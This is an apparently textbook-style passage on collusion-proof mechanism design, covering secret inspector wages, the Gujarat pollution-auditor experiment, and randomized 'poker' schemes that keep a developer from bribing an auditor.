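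Real cartels sometimes come close to this kind of efficiency. Dequiedt cites Pesendorfer's study of auctions for school milk contracts in Florida and Texas, which found that colluding firms bid almost like a single firm. But these were first-price auctions, so the study doesn't show how a cartel would fare against rules designed to obstruct it.

Pavlov's contract may also have other equilibria in which a refusal changes the bidders' beliefs. He removes the harmful ones by adding an option to buy the item immediately, at a price that leaves the highest-value bidder almost as well off as honest play would. He concedes that such additions may have limited practical use. The seller must also know how many bidders might take part.

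High-value bidders lose their veto if the bidders agree to collude over many auctions before learning what each item is worth to them. Wu (2025), in *Posted Price and a Knockout Auction*, studies bidders who compare their average payoffs over time, and a seller who judges each auction by the lowest revenue that collusion could leave it. The seller's best option is to post a price and run the bidders' private auction for them. Running the private auction makes honest play more profitable for the bidders, so fewer collusive deals would leave them better off. With values spread from £0 to £360, the price is about £208 and the average revenue about £139.

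### An outsider who brings money

Che and Kim's main model requires side payments to sum to zero. Their argument still holds if the payments sum to zero only on average, so the agents can borrow from an outsider as long as they repay it on average. Wu also assumes that nobody outside the group subsidises collusion.

A briber with his own stake violates this assumption. In the auction with £75 entry fees, the organiser was £30 short of the money needed to give the item to the higher-value bidder every time. Suppose a repair company would earn £200 from servicing the item if it sold. The plan raises the chance of a sale from three in four to certainty, which is worth £50 on average to the company. The company can cover the £30 shortfall and still gain on average, so the rents no longer prevent the deal.

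The seller still collects its £150. If the seller had its own use for the item, the construction would also charge the bidders the value of that use whenever they took the item. Outside money can therefore change the decision without reducing the designer's payoff, as long as the agents have already accepted the contract. Pavlov leaves open the question of outside funding for cartels that control participation, and notes that a designer who could capture some of the extra money might even welcome collusion.

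The hotel regulator has no such protection, because its payoff depends on whether the hotel is harmful as well as on the decision and the payments. If the developer pays the auditors to hide their evidence, the regulator can't charge anyone for the damage, because it doesn't know about it. A charge for every approval would be the same for harmless and harmful hotels, so the regulator's payoff would still depend on which kind it had approved.

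The regulator could make the developer a party to the official contract, so that his £10 million would count as part of the coalition's own money. Side payments would then sum to zero again, but the regulator still couldn't charge for damage it didn't know about.

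## Does it help to keep an inspector's reward secret?

A regulator that can't see the damage must pay an inspector who can. Jean Tirole's 1986 model shows how large the inspector's reward has to be. In it, a designer hires a supplier without knowing how productive he is, and an inspector sometimes finds hard evidence of his productivity. A productive supplier wants her to hide the evidence, because the designer would use it to cut his pay.

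### Tirole's condition

Suppose a job costs the supplier either 2 or 4, with equal probability, and the designer always wants it done. Without evidence, the designer has to pay 4, so a supplier whose cost is 2 earns a rent of 2. If the inspector proves that his cost is 2, the designer pays him only 2. The supplier will therefore pay her up to 2 to hide the proof. Let *s*₁ be her pay when she produces evidence and *s*₀ her pay when she reports nothing. Tirole's condition for preventing the bribe is

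s₁ − s₀ ≥ the rent that the supplier loses if she reports.

The inspector is still useful even though the designer gives her the 2 saved on the supplier, because the designer can recover the money by lowering her basic pay. If she finds proof for half of the low-cost suppliers, she earns the reward on one job in four, so the designer can cut her basic pay by 0.5 and leave her average income unchanged. In Tirole's model, the inspector dislikes risk and wants extra pay for accepting an uncertain income. This extra pay is a cost of preventing collusion. The designer can lower it by reducing the rent, for instance by ordering less when the inspector finds nothing.

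Later papers changed Tirole's assumptions. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006) let the agent pay the inspector in advance not to look. The designer can ignore such deals if inspection is cheap and likely to succeed, but otherwise it needs a larger gap between *s*₁ and *s*₀. Kessler's *On Monitoring and Collusion in Hierarchies* (2000) found that collusion costs the designer nothing if the inspector monitors the agent's effort and her evidence is hard. Baliga's *Monitoring and Collusion with "Soft" Information* showed that an inspector can be worth hiring even if her evidence is soft.

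### A wage that only the inspector knows

In Tirole's model, the supplier knows exactly how much the inspector loses by staying silent. Ortner and Chassang asked whether a designer could save money by hiding that amount from the briber.

In their model, an inspector who lies loses her wage *w* with probability *q*. A known wage must therefore be at least *b*/*q* to deter a crime that earns the suspect *b*. Suppose that *b* = 100, *q* = ½, and the suspect loses *k* = 200 if she reports him. The known wage must then be at least 200.

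Now suppose that the designer draws the wage at random and tells only the inspector. She accepts a bribe of τ if her wage is below τ/*q*. Let *F*(*w*) be the probability that her wage is at most *w*. A suspect who commits the crime and offers τ can expect

b − k + (k − τ) F(τ/q).

The first two terms are his payoff if she reports him, and the last is what he saves when she accepts the bribe. Crime doesn't pay if the total is at most zero for every bribe he might offer. Setting *w* = τ/*q* turns this into a limit on how many inspectors can have low wages:

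F(w) ≤ (k − b)/(k − qw), for every w from 0 to b/q.

Low wages are cheap, so the designer uses as many as the limit allows. The cheapest distribution is therefore *F*(*w*) = (*k* − *b*)/(*k* − *qw*), and its average wage is

(b/q) × [1 − ((k − b)/b) × ln(k/(k − b))].

With these numbers, half of the inspectors earn nothing, the others earn anything up to 200, and the average wage is about 61. Every bribe up to 100 then costs the suspect his whole gain from the crime:

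| Bribe he offers | Chance that she accepts | Average spending on bribes | Average loss from being reported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 50 | 2/3 | 33 | 67 | 100 |
| 75 | 4/5 | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 0 | 100 |

The cheapest lottery with only two wages pays half of the inspectors 200 and the other half nothing, for an average of 100. This simpler scheme costs more than the full distribution because it makes middling bribes more expensive for the suspect than they need to be. A suspect who offers 50 faces an even chance of refusal, so his average cost is 125. The designer can cut some of the high wages without making such a bribe worthwhile.

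Secrecy saves money because the threat of prosecution partly substitutes for high wages. When everyone knows the wage, the suspect always finds a bribe that the inspector will accept, so nobody is prosecuted. If the wage is secret, a suspect who offers a small bribe risks prosecution. The saving therefore depends on the penalty, *k*. If *k* were 400, the average wage would fall to about 27, but if *k* were 110, it would be about 152.

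Ortner and Chassang compare the two-wage lottery to undercover policing. In New York City's Operation Ampscam, police officers posed as electrical inspectors and arrested contractors who tried to bribe them. A contractor who can't tell officers from ordinary inspectors must either offer enough to tempt everyone or risk arrest.

### Keeping the secret

An inspector with a high wage would like to prove it to the suspect so she can demand a larger bribe. The scheme therefore requires that she have no payslip or contract to show. Claiming a high wage without proof doesn't help her much, because inspectors with low wages would make the same claim.

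The designer also has a reason to cheat. If suspects believe that some inspectors earn high wages, the designer could save money by paying every inspector a low wage. Ortner and Chassang suggest fixing the total budget first and dividing it up afterwards, which removes the temptation.

Unequal pay for the same job may also seem unfair. The designer could instead vary how closely it checks each inspector, since the cost of lying is *qw* and an honest inspector loses nothing from extra scrutiny. A known formula could work too, if it used facts the suspect can't see, such as the inspector's years of service or how many crimes she has reported.

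The timing of the suspect's offer matters more. So far he has committed the crime before approaching the inspector, so a refusal costs him 200. If he can approach her first, he can abandon the crime when she refuses. Ortner and Chassang show that deterring every crime then again requires paying every inspector 200. If the designer tolerates a crime in one case in ten, a secret distribution lowers the average wage to about 134. In this version of the model, the designer always does best by tolerating some crime.

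So far the inspector's wage has been the same whatever she reports, unlike in Tirole's model. Suppose the designer instead pays her 133 for an accusation, 67 for a clean report, and nothing if she is caught lying. If the suspect is guilty, staying silent would cost her 133 minus half of 67, or 100, so the bribe needed to silence her would use up his whole gain. If he is innocent, a false accusation would earn her half of 133, no more than an honest clean report. With the payments known, this contract deters crime at a cost of 67 instead of 200. Keeping their size secret in the same way as before lowers the average cost to about 20.

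### Inspectors who already differ

In practice, suspects already face some uncertainty because inspectors differ in how much they dislike taking bribes. Ortner and Chassang add a private cost η of lying, so an inspector accepts a bribe only if it exceeds *qw* + η. With this cost, secret wages may help the suspect.

Suppose η can be anything from 0 to 200, and compare a known wage of 100 with a secret lottery between 0 and 200. The cost of lying is 50 + η at the known wage. In the lottery it is either η or 100 + η. As before, *k* is 200 and *q* is ½. The designer wants to deter suspects with as large a gain from crime as possible:

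| How reluctance varies | Probability that it is at most η | Largest gain deterred, known wage | Largest gain deterred, secret lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most inspectors have little | √(η/200), a concave function | 150 | 156 |
| Most inspectors have a lot | (η/200)², a convex function | 187.5 | 184 |

At the known wage, a suspect who offers 120 wins over inspectors with a reluctance below 70. Under the lottery, he wins over those below 120 if the wage is 0 and those below 20 if it is 200. If most inspectors are very reluctant, he loses few at the high wage, because few are below 70, and gains many between 70 and 120 at the low wage. The lottery therefore raises his chance of success from 12% to 18.5%. If most inspectors have little reluctance, his losses at the high wage outweigh his gains at the low wage, and his chance falls from 59% to 55%.

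If the distribution of reluctance is strictly concave from 0 to *k*, some secret lottery deters more crime than a known wage equal to the lottery's average. If it is strictly convex, the known wage is best. Most real distributions are probably neither. Ortner and Chassang also prove that a secret lottery helps whenever the suspect's best bribe against a known wage is at most *k*/2, half of his penalty. That condition is more likely to hold if the designer's budget is small.

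### What reports of crime reveal

A designer rarely knows how reluctance varies, so they might test secret wages by checking whether reported crime falls. This test can mislead because the number of reports depends on both how many suspects commit crimes and how many inspectors refuse their bribes.

Reports of crime can rise while crime falls. Suppose that 60 out of 100 suspects commit a crime under the old policy and 10% of their bribes fail, so the designer receives 6 reports. If a new policy cuts the number of crimes to 40 but makes half of the bribes fail, the designer receives 20 reports. Ortner and Chassang prove that switching from a known wage to a secret lottery can move reports and crime in any combination of directions. They cite a study of India by Iyer and colleagues, in which having more women in local government increased reports of crimes against women but reduced the crimes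 themselves.

They found a better way to use the same data. Suppose the designer already pays secret wages of 0, 100 and 200, and the share of inspectors who report a crime rises with the wage:

| Wage | Share of inspectors now | Share who report a crime | Share of inspectors under the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 1% | 50% |
| 100 | 60% | 3% | 0% |
| 200 | 20% | 9% | 50% |

The average reporting rate under the current policy is 3.8%. The current policy and the alternative have the same average wage, 100. If the designer applies the alternative's weights to the existing reporting rates, the average rises to 5%. A small move towards the alternative would therefore reduce crime, and the designer should make it. If only 4% of the inspectors paid 200 had reported a crime, the current average would be 2.8% and the reweighted average 2.5%, so the same move would increase crime.

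More reports are a good sign here because the calculation holds the suspects' behaviour fixed. If the crimes and bribes stay the same, more reports must mean that more bribes fail, which makes crime less profitable. Suspects will adjust their bribes after the change, but if the change is small, adjusting gains them almost nothing because they had already chosen the best bribe.

The designer doesn't need to know the penalty, the chance of detecting a lie or how reluctance varies. If every inspector currently earns the same wage, the designer can try different wages on a few of them without waiting for crime to change.

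The method shows whether crime will rise or fall, but not by how much. After a series of small changes, the designer must wait for bribes to settle and collect new data, and may end up with a policy that is better than nearby ones but not the best overall. The method also assumes that each inspector responds only to her own incentives. If inspectors resent unequal pay and become more willing to take bribes, the reweighted figures will be wrong.

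### A secret that also affects the suspect

In Ortner and Chassang's scheme, the secret matters only to the inspector, since her silence is worth the same to the suspect whatever the inspector's wage. *Sweet Lemons* (von Negenborn and Pollrich, 2020) ties both parties' payments to the same secret. In Pollrich's summary, the designer draws the payments at random and shows them only to the inspector, and both parties then report what they know.

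Suppose the inspector's silence saves the suspect a penalty of 200, so a known reward for evidence would have to be at least 200 to rule out every bribe. The designer instead draws a reward *c* that is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 200 and tells only the inspector. If she reports nothing, the designer pays the suspect 2*c* − 200, which is a fine when *c* is below 100. An innocent suspect breaks even on average. The inspector's silence is now worth 200 + (2*c* − 200), or 2*c*, to a guilty suspect.

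Her silence is always worth more to him than it costs her, so if both knew *c*, they would always make a deal. But if he offers 120 without knowing *c*, she accepts only if her reward is below 120. Her reward is then 60 on average, so her silence is worth an average of 120 to him, which is what he pays. He can't gain from any other offer either. *Sweet Lemons* compares this failure to George Akerlof's model of the used-car market, in which a buyer's offer attracts mainly the worse cars. An organiser couldn't make the deal work, because 2*c*, the value of her silence to him, is also her virtual cost.

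The average reward in this example is 100, half of what a known reward would have to be. The designer can lower it further by making large rewards rarer, but the suspect's payments must then become more extreme. Suppose the probability that the reward is at most *c* is (*c*/200)^(1/9). The average reward falls to 20 and the virtual cost rises to 10*c*, so the designer can make silence worth 10*c* to the suspect. After a clean report, the suspect pays a fine of more than 190 more than half the time, and occasionally receives up to 1,800. An average reward of 2 would require payments of up to 19,800.

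Von Negenborn and Pollrich prove that a designer who could achieve an outcome by observing the inspector's information directly can also achieve it when only the inspector has that information and she can collude with the agent. But the example shows why a designer who wants this protection at almost no cost may need very large rewards and fines. Innocent suspects face the fines too, and limited liability would usually rule out fines that large. Stapenhurst and Clausen's mechanism, the subject of the next section, also relies on private information that the designer creates.

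### Paying environmental auditors in Gujarat

The best field evidence on inspectors' pay comes from Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. They worked with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, India, where highly polluting factories must hire a private auditor to measure their emissions three times a year. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor with a reputation for leniency could expect more business. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, although a proper one at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Some auditors apparently skipped some of the measurements.

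The experiment covered 473 factories over two years. The researchers assigned about half of them to a new system with four parts:

- The researchers chose each factory's auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the engineers'. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

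The engineers also visited some factories under the old system, so Duflo and colleagues could measure how often auditors lied. For particulates, a type of air pollution, auditors reported that 7% of these factories exceeded the legal limit, while the engineers found that 59% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, compared with 19% of the engineers'. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported compliance in 29% of readings.

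The new system reduced these false reports by about 80%. Some firms audited factories under both systems at once and reported higher pollution under the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from hiring more honest firms. The factories also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average. A few extremely dirty factories under the old system affect this estimate, which falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 if the most extreme readings are capped. Most of the reduction was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest factories, which faced the harshest penalties. The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed.

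Random assignment and central payment mainly dealt with an open conflict of interest, since a factory that can legally hire and dismiss its auditor doesn't need a secret bribe. The repeat visits and accuracy bonuses are closer to the theory of collusion because both increase the bribe that a factory would have to pay. The visits raise the chance of detecting a lie, and the bonuses raise what the auditor loses by lying. Duflo and colleagues argue that these measures depend on one another. Without the visits, for instance, side payments could easily undermine higher pay, and they are easier to arrange when a factory picks its own auditor.

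The experiment can't separate these effects, because every factory in the new system received the whole package. The best evidence that the bonuses mattered is that reported pollution jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation when they began, after falling through the first year, though this comparison was not randomised. Higher pay alone probably explains little, because a proper audit cost about 26,000 rupees more than a false one, while average pay rose by only 21,000.

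Duflo and colleagues showed that paying and checking auditors differently can make their reports more honest. They did not observe any bribes or test secret rewards. The factories knew that an engineer might visit, and the auditors knew how their bonuses worked, so the results do not show whether a designer should hide the rewards.

### The same game in a laboratory

Jing and Riyanto (2022), in *Certainty and Severity of Punishment in Crime and Corruption Deterrence*, had 198 students in Singapore play Ortner and Chassang's game. A crime earned the suspect 20 and a report cost him 40. The inspector's wage was secret and changed every round. It was zero half the time and one of three higher amounts otherwise. Each student played 24 rounds in each role, and the instructions didn't mention crime or bribery.

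There were six versions of the game. In theory, self-interested players who don't mind risk would always commit the crime in two of them and never in the other four:

| Chance of detecting a lie | Average wage | Predicted crime rate | Actual crime rate | Inspector took a bribe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 11.5 | 100% | 60% | 38% |
| 75% | 11.5 | 0% | 48% | 23% |
| 50% | 17.25 | 0% | 55% | 28% |
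| 25% | 23 | 100% | 53% | 32% |
| 37.5% | 23 | 0% | 57% | 32% |
| 25% | 34.5 | 0% | 59% | 37% |

The crime rate stayed near one-half throughout. Where the chance of detection was already 50%, raising either that chance or the average wage made inspectors significantly less likely to take bribes. Neither change had a significant effect where detection was rare. Bribery there was slightly more common with higher wages because suspects offered more, but the increase could be due to chance.

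The predictions failed partly because the incentives to avoid crime were weak. Half of the inspectors had a wage of zero and would profit from any bribe. In every version, a student who committed the crime and offered a bribe of 1 could expect to gain 20, pay 0.5 in bribes and lose 20 from being reported. Even a slight taste for risk could outweigh this average loss of 0.5. A designer could make crime clearly unprofitable by setting fewer wages at zero, but this would reduce the savings from secrecy.

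Jing and Riyanto kept wages secret in all six versions of their experiment, so they couldn't compare secret wages with known ones. The experiment tests how suspects and inspectors behave when wages are secret, but not whether secrecy lets a designer deter the same amount of crime for less money.

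## What is the cheapest scheme that blocks every side contract?

Secret wages can make a crime unprofitable, but a suspect who commits one anyway will still offer a bribe, and some inspectors will take it. Deterrence is not enough for the hotel regulator, because a hotel can turn out to be harmful through no fault of the developer's. The auditor must therefore produce her evidence every time she finds some. The "lemons" scheme in *Sweet Lemons* achieves this at almost no cost if at least one of the two parties can pay large fines. But von Negenborn and Pollrich note that limiting payments on one side generally means increasing them on the other, so it seems impossible to limit both at once.

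Stapenhurst and Clausen solve the problem for a regulator that can't fine either party. Their mechanism costs half as much as the known reward of £10.1 million, and they prove that no other scheme in its class is cheaper.

### Two secret numbers and a margin

The regulator draws two random numbers, each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. It privately tells the auditor one number and the developer the other. If the auditor finds no evidence, or hides it, the regulator approves the hotel and pays nothing. If she produces evidence, the regulator refuses permission, reveals both numbers and may pay a prize of £10.1 million to whoever has the higher one. Stapenhurst and Clausen compare this to poker, in which players hold private hands and then reveal them.

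A bribe needs the agreement of both the developer and the auditor. Offering a prize even to the developer of a harmful hotel gives him something to lose by agreeing to the bribe.

The regulator pays £10.1 million only when the higher number is at least twice the lower one. An auditor with 0.8 therefore beats a developer with 0.3, but not one with 0.5. Each player wins a quarter of the time and half the time nobody wins, so the average cost is £5.05 million. If the higher number always won, the regulator would pay £10.1 million every time, as it does with the simple reward.

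Hiding the evidence now gives the players £10 million to share. Suppose the only deal they can make is an equal split. If the developer would accept it whatever his number, an auditor with the number *x* wins a showdown with probability *x*/2, and her expected payoff from one is £5.05 million times *x*. She therefore refuses £5 million if her number is above 0.990. By the same reasoning, the developer refuses if his number is above 0.990.

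The auditor's answer matters only if the developer accepts, so she should now assume that his number is at most 0.990. If her own number is 0.990, the highest remaining, she would again win half the time and again refuses. The cutoff falls to about 0.980, then to 0.971, and so on until nobody accepts.

Clausen and Stapenhurst (2023) prove in *Deterring Bribery with Scotch Hold ’em Poker* that every other fixed split fails too. Let the hotel be worth 1 and the auditor's share be *b*. Suppose the auditor accepts with any number up to *A*, and the developer with any number up to *D*. An auditor with the number *A* would beat an accepting developer with probability *A*/(2*D*). (If *A* is more than twice *D*, she is certain to win and would want more than the whole hotel.) Since the prize is slightly more than 1, she accepts only if *b* is greater than *A*/(2*D*). By the same reasoning, 1 − *b*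 must be greater than *D*/(2*A*). Multiplying the two conditions gives *b*(1 − *b*) > ¼, which no *b* satisfies.

### How an organiser defeats the fixed margin

An organiser can do better than a fixed split by asking the players for their numbers first. In Stapenhurst and Clausen's "win-or-split" contract, the organiser pays each player £1 million for joining, and both tell him their numbers. If either would win the prize, he tells the auditor to produce her evidence, and the winner keeps the full £10.1 million. If neither would win, he tells her to hide the evidence and takes the £10 million profit from the hotel.

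The organiser collects £10 million half the time and always pays £2 million in joining fees, so he makes £3 million on average. Each player averages £3.525 million, compared with £2.525 million without the deal. The regulator approves half of the hotels it should have refused.

The players have no reason to lie to the organiser. They get nothing when the auditor hides the evidence, but a player who can't win would get nothing from a showdown either. The organiser therefore learns their numbers without paying information rent.

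### A random margin

The regulator can repair the mechanism by replacing the fixed half with a random fraction, equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, which nobody sees until the showdown. The higher number wins only if it is still at least as large as the lower one after being multiplied by this fraction. If the numbers are 0.8 and 0.6, the fraction must be at least 0.75, so the higher number wins a quarter of the time. If they are 0.8 and 0.2, it wins three-quarters of the time. In general, it wins with probability 1 minus the ratio of the lower number to the higher one. Stapenhurst and Clausen call this version Handicap Poker.

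A player with the number *x* still wins with probability *x*/2 on average, and the regulator still pays £5.05 million on average. But the organiser can no longer tell who will win. Under the win-or-split contract, every player would now claim to have the number 1, because that claim makes a showdown most likely, which always offers some chance of the prize. The organiser therefore has to pay for honest answers.

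The simplest deal is to hide the evidence every time. The organiser must then pay each player £5.05 million, the amount that a player with the number 1 expects from a showdown. He spends £10.1 million to gain £10 million, even though the players' combined earnings without the deal would have averaged only £5.05 million.

### Why every side contract loses money

Stapenhurst and Clausen use Myerson's method to prove that more elaborate deals also fail. Let the hotel be worth 1 and the prize 1 + ε, where ε is 0.01 in the example. A side contract specifies what the organiser pays the auditor and the developer, and the probability *a*(*x*₁, *x*₂) that the auditor hides her evidence when her number is *x*₁ and the developer's is *x*₂. The organiser keeps the hotel's profit and must at least break even on average. By the revelation principle, side contracts of this kind cover every form of negotiation,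 even if the organiser can choose which equilibrium the players reach.

If the auditor produces her evidence against a developer with a lower number, she wins with probability 1 − *x*₂/*x*₁. This probability rises with *x*₁ at the rate *x*₂/*x*₁². By the envelope formula from the earlier section on private information, her expected payoff *W* from an honest report to the organiser must rise at the rate

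W′(x₁) = (1 + ε) ∫ [1 − a(x₁, x₂)] (x₂/x₁²) dx₂, with x₂ running from 0 to x₁.

An auditor with the number 1 can get (1 + ε)/2 by refusing the deal, so the side contract must give her at least that. Working down from there and averaging over all her possible numbers gives a minimum for her average payoff:

(1 + ε) × (½ − E[(1 − a) x₂/x₁]),

where the average E counts only pairs in which *x*₁ is the higher number, and treats all other pairs as zero. Some of this payoff comes from prizes, which are worth (1 + ε) × E[(1 − *a*)(1 − *x*₂/*x*₁)] to her on average. The organiser must pay the rest. When we subtract the prizes, the terms in *x*₂/*x*₁ cancel, which leaves

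(1 + ε) × (½ − E[1 − a]).

Since the auditor has the higher number half the time, this equals 1 + ε times the probability that she hides the evidence *and* has the higher number. The same calculation for the developer covers the cases where his number is higher. Together, the payments come to at least 1 + ε each time the auditor hides her evidence, and the organiser receives only 1. Any side contract that ever suppresses evidence therefore loses money on average.

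The cancellation explains why the random margin works. Suppose the organiser wants to hide the evidence when the higher number is 0.8. He has to replace the prize that the player with 0.8 expected to win. He also has to pay more rent to players with lower numbers, who could claim to have 0.8:

| Lower number | Expected prize given up | Extra information rent | Total cost of hiding the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
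| 0.2 | £7.575m | £2.525m | £10.1m |
| 0.6 | £2.525m | £7.575m | £10.1m |
| 0.79 | £0.126m | £9.974m | £10.1m |

A deal is most tempting when the numbers are close, because the players are then unlikely to win a prize. But rents are also highest in those cases. Under the fixed margin, the organiser could hide the evidence then without paying any rent.

### Why nothing cheaper works

To show that no scheme costs less than half the hotel's value, Stapenhurst and Clausen consider a single side contract that splits the £10 million equally. A scheme that blocks every side contract must block this one.

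Suppose at first that both players accept the bribe, whatever they have learned from the regulator. If nobody gained by refusing, the bribe would succeed, so one player must prefer to refuse after receiving certain messages. Say that player is the auditor, and she receives such messages in 10% of cases. The regulator must then pay her more than £5 million on average in those cases.

Now suppose that everyone else still accepts. Again, some of the remaining types must prefer to refuse, perhaps 10% of the developer's types. A developer of one of these types compares the bribe with what he would earn in the cases where the auditor accepts. To make him refuse, the regulator must pay him an average of more than £5 million across the auditor's remaining 90% of types. This covers a new 9% of all cases. We can repeat the step until every case is covered, which makes the regulator's average cost more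 than £5 million.

The regulator can get as close to £5 million as it likes by making the prize only slightly larger than the hotel's profit. It can't reach exactly £5 million, because indifferent players might accept the bribe. The proof requires that the regulator never take money from the players, since fines could offset the payments. In this class of schemes, the regulator also pays nothing when it approves the hotel.

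The argument adapts one from *Informationally Robust Trade and Limits to Contagion* (Carroll, 2016), about two people who can accept or reject a deal on fixed terms. In one example, the deal is worth 2 in total. There is an 80% chance that both people gain 1, a 10% chance that the first gains 3 and the second loses 1, and a 10% chance of the reverse. Carroll proved that, whatever the two people know, some equilibrium achieves at least 60% of the possible gain. Carroll also found that, when a deal is sure to be worthwhile in total, public information can do as much damage as private information.

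A publicly known reward of £5.05 million for the auditor would also block an equal split of the hotel's profit, just as cheaply as poker does. But the developer would then offer her £6 million instead. The regulator needs private information because the players can negotiate the terms.

### One informed player or two

Schemes that inform only the auditor are simpler, but Stapenhurst and Clausen show that they cost more. If the auditor receives one of only two messages, the cheapest scheme uses a coin toss that the developer doesn't see. When the auditor produces evidence, the regulator pays her £5 million if the coin landed heads, and pays the developer £10 million if it landed tails.

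If the developer offers the auditor less than £5 million, she accepts only after tails, when the regulator would have paid him £10 million anyway. If he offers £5 million, she always accepts and he keeps £5 million, which is no better than his even chance of £10 million. A small bonus breaks the tie. This scheme costs £7.5 million on average, or ¾ of the hotel's value.

More messages reduce the cost, because the regulator can match the auditor's rewards more closely to the bribes she might receive. In the cheapest scheme with one informed player, the regulator draws a number *x* between 0 and 1 and shows it only to the auditor. If *x* is at most 1/*e*, about 0.37, the developer receives £10 million when evidence comes out and the auditor receives nothing. If *x* is larger, the auditor receives £10 million times 1 − 1/(*ex*), which can be up to about £6.3 million.

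No bribe leaves the developer better off than the £3.7 million or so he expects without one. If he offers £2 million, the auditor accepts 46% of the time and he keeps £8 million when she does, which averages about £3.7 million. If he offers £5 million, she accepts 74% of the time and he keeps £5 million, which averages about the same.

| What the regulator does | Average cost, leaving out the small bonus |
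|---|---|
| Promises the auditor a known reward | £10m |
| Tosses a coin and tells only the auditor | £7.5m, or ¾ of the hotel's value |
| Draws a number and tells only the auditor | £6.32m, or 1 − 1/*e* |
| Draws a number for each player | £5m, or ½ |

Informing both players therefore saves the regulator about £1.3 million compared with the best scheme that informs only one. When both are informed, each must worry about what the other's willingness to deal reveals.

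### Keeping the suspect's incentive to comply

The developer's prize can discourage him from protecting the local wildlife, because he receives it only when the auditor finds evidence against him. Suppose he can protect the wildlife by spending £2 million on new habitats. If he does, the auditor finds evidence of harm 10% of the time, and if he doesn't, she finds it 35% of the time. Under the basic scheme, his average prize when evidence comes out is £2.525 million. He expects about £7.25 million in total if he builds the habitats and £7.38 million if he doesn't.

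He will build them only if his average prize is at most £2 million. Stapenhurst and Clausen achieve this by biasing the game in the auditor's favour. The regulator chooses a share *s* for the auditor and 1 − *s* for the developer. It then draws a number for each player, where the probability that the number is at most *z* is *z* raised to the power of that player's share. It draws a random fraction for each player in the same way. A player with a larger share tends to get higher numbers and an easier margin.

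With these distributions, the auditor has the higher number with probability *s*, and when she does, she wins with probability *s*. Her chance of winning is therefore *s*², and the developer's is (1 − *s*)². A share of about 0.555 for the auditor reduces the developer's average prize to £2 million and raises the auditor's to £3.11 million. The total is £5.11 million, only about 1% more than in the equal game. With a share of 1, the auditor would always win, and the scheme would become the known reward again.

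The developer must decide about the habitats before he learns his number. Otherwise, a high number would make him hope for evidence against himself.

The regulator can use the same method to raise the auditor's average prize enough to cover the cost of a careful inspection. Stapenhurst and Clausen also suggest lowering her share if she could fabricate evidence at some cost. A lower share would protect the regulator only if she too had to decide whether to fabricate before seeing her number, because once she sees the number 1, she expects much more than the average prize.

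### More players and a smaller bill

Adding a second auditor with a known reward saved the regulator nothing in the first section, but in the poker scheme it cuts the cost by a third. The regulator gives a number to each auditor and to the developer. The player with the highest number wins only if that number, multiplied by the random fraction, is still at least as large as the second-highest. With *n* players in the equal version, each wins with probability 1/*n*², so the regulator pays the prize only one time in *n*.

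This smaller average payment is enough because the organiser must satisfy everyone. A player with the number 1 wins with probability 1/*n*, and anyone can claim to be that player. To hide the evidence every time, the organiser must therefore pay all *n* players £10.1 million divided by *n*:

| Players, including the developer | Payment each needs for silence | Total payment | Regulator's average cost |
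|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | £5.05m | £10.1m | £5.05m |
| 3 | £3.37m | £10.1m | £3.37m |
| 5 | £2.02m | £10.1m | £2.02m |
| 10 | £1.01m | £10.1m | £1.01m |

Clausen (2023), in *Deterring bribery with Scotch Hold'em Poker*, concludes that regulators should hire competing auditors for each case. The auditors' fees limit how many are worth hiring. A second auditor saves £1.68 million each time evidence turns up. If that happens in one case out of ten, the saving averages about £170,000 per case, and a third auditor would save only half as much.

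The result also depends on two assumptions, one of which is that every player must agree to the deal, so a single auditor can ruin it by producing her evidence. Under majority voting, a briber facing 11 reporters needs to bribe only six.

The other assumption is that either all the auditors find the evidence or none of them does. If only one of two auditors finds it, the developer has to bribe only her. In the three-player game, neither she nor the developer ever expects more than £3.37 million from a showdown, so both can profit from a £10 million hotel. Stapenhurst and Clausen leave open what the regulator should pay when some auditors report evidence and others don't. Until someone answers that question, the scheme suits auditors who examine the same documents better than auditors who search independently.

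### Where the scheme could fail

The regulator keeps its costs down by making the prize only slightly larger than the hotel's profit, so the organiser may lose as little as £0.1 million on each deal. If the auditor and the developer expect to meet again, a reputation for being open to bribes could easily be worth more than that.

Acemoglu, in *A Dynamic Model of Collusion*, found that an inspector and the person she inspects can collude without a side contract. For this to work, she must expect to profit from a continuing relationship, and he must be able to threaten those profits credibly. A developer who helps choose his own auditor could make such a threat.

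Stapenhurst and Clausen suggest assigning auditors at random, as the researchers did in Gujarat, so that the same people rarely meet twice. This is difficult where there are few auditors or a handful of large firms. Another possibility is to combine several projects into a single game.

The regulator could also pair people who value the future differently. Jonathan Glover and Eunhee Kim studied this idea in teams of two workers who might agree to shirk. According to a Columbia Business School summary, they recommend pairing a patient worker with an impatient one and giving the impatient one stronger incentives against collusion. The patient worker then loses more by giving a bribe than the impatient one gains from it. Their model concerns effort at work, so it supports the idea for auditors only by analogy.

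A larger prize gives more protection, and each extra £1 million in the prize costs the regulator £0.5 million on average. For example, if the bank from the first section might add its £4 million to the bribe, the prize must be more than £14 million and the scheme costs just over £7 million.

A larger prize also means that players need fewer steps of reasoning to refuse a fixed split. The earlier argument takes 70 rounds to bring the cutoff for an equal split below one-half when the prize is £10.1 million, but only four when it is £12 million. Players who think just a few steps ahead might accept the split at £10.1 million but are much less likely to at £12 million. In the laboratory version of the secret-wage game, many students committed the crime when the average loss from doing so was small, which is another reason to avoid small margins.

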